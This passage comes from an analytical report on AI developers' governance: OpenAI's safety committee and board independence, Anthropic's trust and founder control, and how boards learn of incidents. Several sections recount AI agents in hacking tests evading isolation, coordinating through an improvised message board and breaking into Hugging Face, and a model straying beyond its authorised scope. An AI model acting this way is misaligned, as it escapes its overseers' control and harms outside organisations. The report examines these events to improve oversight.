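- how long the committee has to decide, and whether silence counts as consent
- whether its approval is also necessary for training a model or using it inside the company
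- what happens if management goes ahead without it.

The Foundation's board has also passed a resolution on the scope of the committee's authority, but OpenAI has not released it either. Not For Private Gain presumes that OpenAI is complying with paragraph 9, but notes that OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the contractual right, including whether it is still in place. Publishing these documents would do OpenAI little harm. A list of the decisions that need the committee's approval would not help anyone steal or misuse a model.

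### How the SSC has used its power

The best evidence that the SSC uses its authority is testimony from its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript. Kolter said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions it had asked for information or data before its final review, which also ended up delaying a model. He said the company had not pushed back.

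Kolter's testimony is better evidence than a company's own description of its governance, because he was under oath and gave a number. It also suggests that the SSC works more closely with management than the framework implies. A committee that conducts a "final review" sees models before release and can delay a release by asking a question that nobody has answered yet. A director with no formal veto could do the same if management does not want to launch without answering.

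The testimony still leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the committee. In the passages that the coalition quotes, Kolter did not name the models, give the reasons or say how long the delays lasted. Two formal requests might be a lot out of ten reviewed releases, but very few out of a hundred. He spoke of requesting delays, which is milder than ordering them. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has only asked for delays that management did not much mind. A request that would have made OpenAI give up a major launch would be a harder test of management's respect.

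### The decisions on Astra

The company faced such a launch with Astra. After its preliminary finding of August 7, 2026, OpenAI extended its strictest monitoring to all use of the model with tools, and many Astra workloads stayed on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. It confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on September 1 and began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

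OpenAI announced these decisions in the company's name. "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold", it wrote on September 1. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke to Axios in August about the urgency of improving safety practices. He did not say in those remarks who had made each decision. Under the framework, the decision to release belonged to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or to someone he had designated.

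Whoever made the decision on Astra had unusual freedom, because the 2025 framework does not contain the Critical standard of protection that OpenAI had promised to specify before further developing a model at that level. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI was improvising Astra's protections, which included isolated testing environments and tighter network access, when it should have been drawing on standards it had already written. OpenAI can fairly reply that its promise to specify the protections did not require publishing them in the framework first. But the same people may have decided what the standard was and whether Astra met it, while OpenAI was preparing to sell the model. Independent approval would therefore have been more valuable for Astra than for almost any earlier release.

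It is not clear whether the SSC gave one. The coalition wrote its September report after the Critical rating but does not mention the committee having any part in the rating. It asks OpenAI to disclose when the SSC has used its power to delay or halt a model. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation into the Hugging Face incident, but that is separate from reviewing Astra. The SSC may still have been involved, because OpenAI's leaders were supposed to brief it on major releases, and it would be surprising if they had left this one out.

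On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CNBC that the company had "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. In the remarks quoted, she did not say who had applied that standard.

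Several accounts would fit these facts. The SAG may have recommended against release and management may have agreed. Management may have decided before the SAG finished its work. Or the SSC may have requested a third delay. Who made the decision affects what happens next, because management can reverse its own decision at any time, whereas a halt ordered by the SSC would presumably last until the SSC lifted it. In any case, OpenAI gave up a planned launch the day before its annual developers' conference, which is evidence that its procedure can stop a launch.

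### Other developers

A few of the other companies' 2025 frameworks identify who decides. At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for the AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision on deploying a high-risk model. When a model exceeds a threshold, Amazon sends the results to the senior vice-president in charge of developing it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Amazon's senior leaders approve the protections before release. Google DeepMind requires a suitable internal governance body to find the safety case adequate, but does not specify which one. None of the three reserves the decision on a particular model for its board.

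### Approval, veto or notification

These procedures give boards three kinds of rights over a model. Each has a different effect on how fast the company can move, what the directors know when the decision is made, and who is responsible if it turns out badly.

| Board's right | Speed | Knowledge | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | The model waits for the directors | They see the evidence before the decision, though management selects it | They share responsibility for the release |
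| Veto | The model goes ahead unless they act | They must learn about the problem in time | They can say only that they did not object |
| Notification afterwards | The model does not wait | They see the evidence when the model may already be in use | Management owns the decision, and the directors answer for their response |

The stronger objection to advance approval is that directors have limited attention. Large developers release models and updates so often that directors who had to approve every one would soon be signing papers they had barely read. They would then share responsibility for the releases without having added any judgment. Delay is a weaker objection, because a committee that can meet by video within three days adds only three days to a release that took months to prepare.

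Speed matters far more when something has to stop. At OpenAI, staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company has also built a "control room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post. A board could not act that quickly and should not have to. As many competent people as possible should have the power to stop a model, because a mistaken pause usually wastes only time and money. A slower and more independent body is useful for deciding whether a model may start or restart.

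Advance approval also makes it easier to establish later who was responsible. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the for-profit company and the OpenAI Foundation, whose board committee holds the halting power, as defendants. He alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing models despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court has tested the claims. If the case proceeds, the state's lawyers will want to know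 who allowed the testing to continue, and a signed approval would be much better evidence of that than a committee's unused right to object.

A company could therefore require advance board approval for only a few rare decisions and let the board rely on a veto for the rest. The obvious candidates are the first model to reach the company's highest risk level and any release that goes against the advice of its safety reviewers. Astra would have qualified as the first Critical model. Restarting after an emergency halt also belongs on the list, because the people most eager to end a halt are likely to be those whose work it interrupted. OpenAI had such a halt when it stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around network restrictions on September 20.

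## What makes an overseeing body independent

A signed approval shows who made a decision, but it adds little safety if the people signing would never refuse. A body that oversees management is independent when it can reach a decision the chief executive dislikes and see the company carry it out. Four questions help to judge whether it can:

- Who appoints the members, and who can remove them?
- What do the members stand to gain or lose from the decision?
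- Do they also owe loyalty to somebody with an interest in the outcome?
- Would their decision survive an open conflict with the chief executive?

Companies usually report only formal independence, which means roughly that a director is not an employee and has no large financial tie to the company. This standard can be loose. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director who runs one of the company's customers can qualify if the customer's payments are no more than 5% of the company's revenue. At an AI company with $20 billion in revenue, the chief executive of a customer that spends $1 billion a year could count as independent if the board saw no other obstacle.

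Delaware's judges also look at personal ties. In the Blue Bell case, the state's Supreme Court doubted that a retired finance chief could judge the company's leading family impartially, because the family had supported his whole career and had led a campaign to name a college building after him.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board had six members and controlled the whole organisation. On November 17, four of them dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

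On paper, the outside directors on OpenAI's non-profit board were very independent. No investor could remove them, they held no shares in OpenAI, and their legal duty was to the non-profit's mission. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars without getting a seat on the board, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, who was himself a director, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many employees had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which the dismissal put in doubt. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce,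 became chair, a post he still held when Observer published *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or letting Altman respond.

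Toner said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Her account is compatible with WilmerHale's finding, since directors can stop trusting what a chief executive tells them without believing that any particular product is unsafe. But the review had its own independence problem, because the two directors who oversaw it, Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

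Later testimony supports the criticism of the board's methods. In a deposition for *Musk v. Altman* in October 2025, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the outside directors, in which he accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of his evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He said the board was inexperienced and had rushed the process.

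OpenAI's directors had secure seats, no shares and one clear duty, but they still could not make Altman's dismissal last. They had the legal power to remove him but could not make employees stay and work for his successor. They also gave staff almost no explanation, so employees had little reason to side with them. A detailed public account might have changed some minds, although the risk of losing the planned share sale would still have given employees a reason to oppose the board.

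One reason to give a safety committee a specific power over releases is that, without it, directors who disagree with the chief executive may have no strong option short of dismissal. A narrower decision, such as asking for three more weeks of tests on a model, is easier to defend, and few employees will resign over it.

### A safety committee without the chief executive

OpenAI's first Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would have struggled to oversee the company independently. When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, six of its nine members worked for the company. These were Sam Altman, the chief executive, and five heads of technical teams. The other three were outside directors (OpenAI, 2024). The committee's first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes, so Altman and his managers were reviewing their own work. It could only make recommendations to the full board, on which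 Altman also sat.

In September 2024, after a 90-day review by its Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI turned the committee into an oversight body without Sam Altman or any other employee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The employees who left the committee knew the most about the models. They could still brief it, but they no longer voted on whether their own work was good enough.

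The change determined who sat on the committee, but OpenAI could have reversed it. The restructuring agreements of October 2025 made that harder.

### What the restructuring agreements require

Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the agreements, several of which protect the OpenAI Foundation's control of the for-profit company. The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors through a special class of shares. The company needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells major assets or weakens the rights attached to those shares. The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission, or to a reduction in those rights.

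Other terms concern the people who exercise this control:

- A majority of the company's directors must be independent, and only independent directors may sit on its audit, pay and nominating committees.
- The chair of the SSC may sit only on the Foundation's board, but can observe the company's board meetings.
- By late October 2026, at least one more director had to serve on the Foundation's board alone.
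- Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on the duties they owe to each.

The last two terms respond to the biggest weakness in the arrangement, which is that the Foundation is supposed to supervise the company but largely the same people run both. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Altman, the company's chief executive, is one of them, so he helps govern the charity that appoints his supervisors.

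### Does the overlap matter?

A director who serves on the boards of both the Foundation and the company owes the Foundation loyalty to its mission, but must usually balance that mission against shareholders' interests when acting for the company. If the company wanted to sell a large stake to an investor who would demand faster growth, the sale might benefit shareholders but harm the mission, and the director would have to consider it in both roles.

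On safety and security, the legal conflict is much smaller, because the mission-only rule bars directors from considering shareholders' financial interests even when they act for the company. In principle, a dual director should reach the same answer in either role. The overlap also helps in practice, because directors who attend the company's meetings will know about problems with a model sooner than outsiders would.

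But the legal rule doesn't solve the problem of directors judging their own work. If they approve a tight launch schedule at a company board meeting in the morning, they are poorly placed to decide for the Foundation that afternoon whether it left enough time for testing, because finding that it didn't would mean admitting their own mistake. A separate board would have less reason to defend the schedule.

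The training is unlikely to make the board much more independent. The company's chief compliance officer delivers it with outside counsel, so board members are taught where their loyalties lie by an employee of the company they oversee. The training may still help explain which legal duty applies to which decision. *Not For Private Gain* asks whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers, who could advise it when its interests and the company's diverge.

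Taylor chairs both boards, and his testimony in *Musk v. Altman* suggests that he sees the Foundation's role as narrow. When a lawyer asked whether the Foundation had staff for safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The coalition took this as a sign that the Foundation neglects its oversight role. That reading is harsh, since the question was about research staff, but it would be reassuring to hear Taylor describe the Foundation as a supervisor as well.

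### What OpenAI's directors stand to gain

In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez, chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, to its boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). OpenAI profiles both banks as customers on its website. A customer that depends on OpenAI's models may prefer an early release to a delay for safety, though a bank also has good reasons to want models that do not break into computer systems.

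Vince will chair the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. Under the agreements, only independent directors may serve on that committee, so OpenAI presumably considers Vince independent even though he is the chief executive of a customer. He could well qualify under a standard like Nasdaq's. OpenAI has not published the standard it uses or a list of the directors who meet it.

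D'Angelo's position is more directly relevant to the SSC. *OpenAI Report Card* lists him, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as holding equity in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. A chipmaker benefits when its customers train and run more models. Nothing in the review shows that the stake influenced D'Angelo's safety decisions, and he may have stayed out of the contract negotiations. But the stake still raises a question about his independence that would not arise for a committee member with no interest in a supplier.

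The Foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI. Its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If halting a major model reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose almost $17 billion, many times the $1 billion or more it planned to spend in 2026. Its directors would not lose that money personally, but they would have to give up funding for medical research and other good causes to prevent a harm that might never happen. The Foundation could reduce this pressure by gradually selling some shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere, as long as it kept the special class of shares that gives it control.

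### Paul Christiano's appointment

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as its second separate director on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano had led OpenAI's research on preventing misalignment from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also joined the SSC. The Foundation made him a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he can hear the board's discussions without owing duties to the company's shareholders.

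Christiano has already shown he is willing to criticise OpenAI, and the Foundation could easily have met the deadline by choosing someone less critical. In a statement on joining, reported by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, he said he saw a significant risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

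Christiano has a second loyalty, to the government rather than to investors. He remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests advanced models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This protects other companies from having an OpenAI overseer inspect their systems, but it also deprives the government of one of its best-qualified evaluators.

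The critics' report card gives OpenAI little credit for the appointment and calls it the minimum the agreements required. That criticism is fair for the Foundation's board, where directors who sit on both boards still outnumber the others nine to two. The SSC is more evenly split. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are all still members, three of its five members sit on both boards, and Kolter and Christiano need only one of them to form a majority.

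The Foundation's full board, which dual directors dominate, can probably change the SSC's membership. The agreements guarantee that the SSC will exist and that its chair will serve only the Foundation, but not that the chair will be Kolter. If the committee blocks an important release, outsiders should watch for changes in its membership over the following months.

### The missing mission report

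The agreements also require the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found none in early September 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one since, although the first anniversary of the restructuring passed in late October. OpenAI might argue that it can only report on its first year once that year has ended. That would justify a short delay, but the argument becomes less convincing as the delay grows.

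The report would be a natural place for OpenAI to name the directors it considers independent, explain how dual directors have handled conflicts, and say whether the Foundation will keep its powers after a stock market listing. The public, the intended beneficiary of the mission, depends on this report, whereas investors will receive a prospectus before any listing.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

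Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) does better than the SSC on most of the four questions. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in 2023, they serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so the chief executive cannot replace them.

The trustees' main power is to choose directors. Their special class of shares elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Mowshowitz notes a complication over one of these four seats, and losing control of even one would cost the trustees their majority.

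The trustees were slow to use their power to choose directors. In 2024 critics complained that they had chosen only one when they were entitled to choose more. The Trust had also shrunk from five members to three, none of them a technical expert on AI. Christiano, one of the original trustees, had left to join the government. The trustees chose Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both have run large companies, but neither is a specialist in AI safety. Mowshowitz similarly thinks the Trust itself looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

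That criticism has been stronger since April 2026, when the trustees gained their powers over outside reviews. A trustee with no technical background can recognise a conflict of interest but may struggle to tell whether a proposed reviewer is the right person to find flaws in a biology test. The trustees could hire an adviser to help them judge this.

The directors whom the trustees choose do not work for the Trust. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time magazine in 2024 that these directors still owe duties to shareholders, and he was confident that Anthropic would not repeat what had happened at OpenAI. The balancing rule lets Anthropic's directors accept a large financial loss, so some critics went too far when they inferred from his comments that the board could never dismiss the chief executive if doing so would greatly reduce profits.

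### Anthropic's founders after the listing

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 also gave its founders a strong position. The seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president, control the Founder LLC, which holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a majority of the seven decides how to use that share, so four people can outvote all other ordinary shareholders combined on those matters.

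The trustees still elect their four directors separately, though on Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. The employees would vote on a narrow set of issues through special shares, with votes roughly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

The four directors chosen by Anthropic's trustees could dismiss Amodei by four votes to three if he insisted on releasing a model they considered too dangerous. The founders could not reverse this through an ordinary shareholder vote, because they do not elect those four directors. If Mowshowitz is right, however, they could ask employees to join them in voting to overrule the Trust. A similar alliance of executives and staff defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023, though by threatening to leave rather than by voting.

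The employees' vote could also protect the Trust. If employees thought the directors were right about the model, they could refuse to join the founders, and the dismissal would stand. The outcome would depend largely on which employees held the most votes and how much they stood to lose from a delay. To persuade the staff, the directors would have to explain their reasons much better than OpenAI's board did.

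Founder control eventually ends. If fewer than three founders remain in the Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' share and the employees' special shares disappear, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trustees would then be in a much stronger position. But this could be decades away, and the most important decisions about AI may come much sooner.

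Anthropic defends the arrangement as protection from market pressure. Its filing described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warned investors that the company's decisions may conflict with their financial interests. Amazon and Google each own stakes worth more than $100 billion, but strategic partners like them hold shares that carry almost no votes. The arrangement offers good protection against investors forcing an unsafe release, but it doesn't address the possibility that the founders will be wrong.

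On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make Anthropic's systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators. That reading is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A chief executive's promise also cannot show that anyone else could stop him if he broke it.

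### Founder control elsewhere

As a "controlled company," Anthropic is exempt from Nasdaq's requirement that a majority of directors be independent, though it may still choose to have an independent majority. Several of its competitors also have controlling shareholders. Oversight depends on whether the person in control is also the chief executive.

| Company | Who controls the shareholder vote | What happens if directors oppose the chief executive |
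|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders, together | The directors could dismiss Sundar Pichai, but would need the founders' support to make it last |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive | Zuckerberg could replace the directors |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, founder and chief executive | Musk could replace the directors |
| Microsoft | No single person or group | The directors could dismiss Satya Nadella, and would then answer to thousands of shareholders |

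Directors at Meta may be formally independent, well informed and brave, but Zuckerberg can remove them at the next election. They could still embarrass him by resigning publicly or refusing to sign a document. Outside shareholders have even less influence. The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted activists' proposals on children's safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue.

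Microsoft's board has the strongest position of the four in a dispute with its chief executive. But its directors answer to investors who mostly want higher profits, and neither a trust nor a charity has a say in choosing them. The directors may be less willing to dismiss a chief executive who makes money by risking other people's safety than one who loses money.

### Should the board answer to investors?

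Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024, based on their experience at OpenAI, that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and they called for governments to regulate AI companies. On this view, a better-designed board would help only a little, because investors and employees with valuable shares would still find a way to defeat it.

There is a serious case for making boards answer to investors instead. Trustees who choose their own successors may be wrong for years, and nobody can replace them. Investors can remove directors who perform badly, and they often know how to question managers. They also lose money in a disaster, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could cause damage too large to insure. OpenAI's 2023 board could dismiss a chief executive without explaining itself, and a defender of investor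 control would say that the resistance it met was a useful correction.

Shareholders cannot lose more than they have invested. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion can release a model that would add $100 billion to its value, but with a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The shareholders' expected loss is at most about $20 billion, or 1% of the company's value, so the release looks profitable to them. The expected damage to everyone is $200 billion, twice the potential gain. A board that served only its investors would release the model even if it fully understood the risk.

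Investors are better suited to overseeing ordinary business risks than catastrophic ones. For catastrophic risks, Toner and McCauley are right that a board needs support from outside the company, but that support can also strengthen a private arrangement. If Altman defied an order from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release, the attorneys general could go to court over the agreements OpenAI signed. The directors who dismissed him in November 2023 had no such agreement to rely on.

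## What the board is told

An order from the SSC to halt a model might hold even if the chief executive opposed it, but the committee can only give the order if it knows of a reason to. To prevent a release, it needs to be warned beforehand.

Information reaches a board in three ways. Managers give scheduled briefings, either on fixed dates or before an event such as a release. Staff escalate incidents that cannot wait for the next briefing by passing them up the company straight away. Directors can also investigate for themselves by talking to engineers, asking for original documents or reading the news. If a board relied on scheduled briefings alone, it might not learn about an incident that began just after one briefing until the next.

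### Briefings and escalation on paper

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised scheduled briefings. Since April 2026, Anthropic's RSP has guaranteed the LTBT regular briefings in addition to the Risk Reports the company sends to the trustees and directors. In 2024, OpenAI promised to brief the SSC on major releases. It also promised the committee regular reports on current and future models, including how they behaved after release, and regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. The full board would get periodic briefings.

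Briefings tied to releases can miss models that a company doesn't plan to release. The model that did most of the damage in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The SSC could have attended every release briefing without hearing about the prototype. The regular reports might have covered it, depending on what OpenAI counts as a "future" model.

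Neither company appears to have published a rule on which incidents staff must escalate to the board, or how fast. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers to an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which staff judge how severe an incident is and notify "appropriate internal teams". The plan is not public, and it may require staff to notify the SSC. OpenAI does publicly require staff to present material updates of the framework to the committee.

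After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it would add an escalation protocol for models that act against their developers' intentions. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the protocol will define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop an activity or approve restarting it. The description does not include a step for telling the SSC, the committee that can halt OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore has no public deadline for telling the committee about a critical safety incident, although SB 53 gives it 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services.

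Anthropic's models also got into other organisations' systems during tests, as Not For Private Gain notes. Anthropic does not appear to have publicly disclosed when its directors and trustees learned of this.

### What OpenAI's board missed in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Helen Toner, a director at the time of the launch, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice and learned about the launch on Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI has said that this was a temporary arrangement and that he had no financial interest in the fund.

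Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's dismissal, replied in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They also wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming. Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection.

Taylor and Summers explained why managers might not have thought the ChatGPT launch needed a special notice to the board, but their explanation does not contradict Toner's claim that nobody gave one. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days. If Toner is right, the directors missed such an important launch because the managers had underestimated it. A company that escalates only what its managers consider important will sometimes fail to tell its board about important events, even if everyone is honest.

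The test in India was a more serious failure because it bypassed a safety check. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve such uses first, but in late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users there without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft initially denied to the New York Times that the test had involved GPT-4, then acknowledged that it had used an early version without the board's prior review.

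Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, writes in *The Optimist* (2025) that OpenAI's outside directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned it during the meeting. Hagey also writes that Altman assured the board that the joint safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the documents, she found that it had approved only one. Altman may have been mistaken rather than dishonest, and his general objection to Toner's account does not settle which.

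In both cases the directors learned the truth through their own contacts and questions. That speaks well of Toner and of the employee in the hallway, but a board cannot count on having either. If the director had not met the employee, the board might have kept believing that the joint safety board was reviewing every test.

### Who knew about the agents, and when

On paper, OpenAI's board was much better placed to hear bad news by 2026, because the company had promised the SSC regular reports. The weeks before the Hugging Face attack tested whether warnings would reach the committee.

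The attack began during routine internal tests of hacking skill. OpenAI gave the tests to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, and tried to isolate them from one another and from the internet. The agents got around both restrictions. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report and its first announcement.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew | Had anyone told the SSC? |
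|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used an improvised message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | One internal team | Not disclosed |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to the agents and their message board; on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required" | The responders and on-call staff | Not disclosed |
| July 4–5 | Agents' activity crashed a server, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Responders and the leaders in charge of incident response | Not disclosed |
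| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | Whoever approved the restart, whom OpenAI has not named | Not disclosed |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Apparently nobody | There was no report to pass on |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack | Responders, then executive leaders | Yes, by the public announcement on July 21 |

One OpenAI team had seen the message board in May, and different staff found it again on June 27. Yet the leaders who handled the crash on July 5 did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They treated the crash as a security problem with one piece of software and fixed the flaws they knew about. They let the tests start again two days later, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

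Each decision looks more reasonable on its own than in sequence. An agent that reaches a website during training might seem like an ordinary bug, and a large company gets far too many security alerts to send them all to its directors. On June 27 the on-call staff could see agents misbehaving, but in a hacking test, which is meant to elicit some misbehaviour. By July 5 there was much less excuse, because responders had evidence of an administrator-level compromise on a system they had linked to the agents a week earlier. On July 6 OpenAI told JFrog, the outside company that makes the server software, about the flaw. OpenAI has not disclosed whether its own safety committee was also warned before the tests resumed.

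OpenAI acknowledged in its August 26 post that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of misalignment contributed to the incident, and that some of those signs "should have" led to an earlier response. The technical report, published the same day, used "could have" instead. According to Not For Private Gain, an employee had also acknowledged that related incidents had been "happening for a while".

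The public record is consistent with two different failures. If nobody told the SSC before July 20, the company's reporting failed. If the committee heard on July 6, its judgment failed, because it either let the tests resume or did not react in time. The difference matters legally because the duty of oversight requires directors to respond to warnings they receive. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the date the committee first heard about the message board.

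### The SSC and the investigation

The first public sign that the SSC knew of the problem was in the announcement itself, where OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new restrictions and how much they slowed research. Three days later, a spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI later promised to take the completed review to the SSC and the SAG under the Preparedness Framework.

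In the technical report, OpenAI stated that the investigation and repairs were subject to review under its safety governance processes, and it described the SSC's role in general terms. OpenAI did not disclose what the committee asked, whether it disagreed with management, or whether it changed the plan. The committee may have done a great deal, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word that it oversaw the work.

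The arrangement also has a built-in conflict of interest, because an investigation into why nobody stopped the tests should cover what the SSC knew and did, and a committee cannot investigate itself impartially. OpenAI did bring in METR and the research group Redwood Research, but it asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The tests resumed on July 7, after the sightings in May, the advice on June 27 and the response to the crash, so the independent reviewers did not examine the escalation failures. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing those itself.

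### Part-time directors and full-time problems

Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, told the Associated Press in 2025 that the committee's work covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", according to Fortune (2025). These issues include weapons of mass destruction and chatbots that damage users' mental health. Paul Christiano has since joined as the committee's second expert on AI, but all its members are part-time directors.

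In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Not For Private Gain. A director who spent ten seconds on each would need 194 hours, or almost five working weeks. Directors therefore need someone to summarise the evidence, and it matters whom that person works for.

At present, the board probably gets its information from someone in management. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The restructuring agreements require the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, under a contract that OpenAI has not published. The coalition rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this requirement. That may be too harsh, since the committee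 could have unannounced help, but OpenAI could respond by publishing a headcount.

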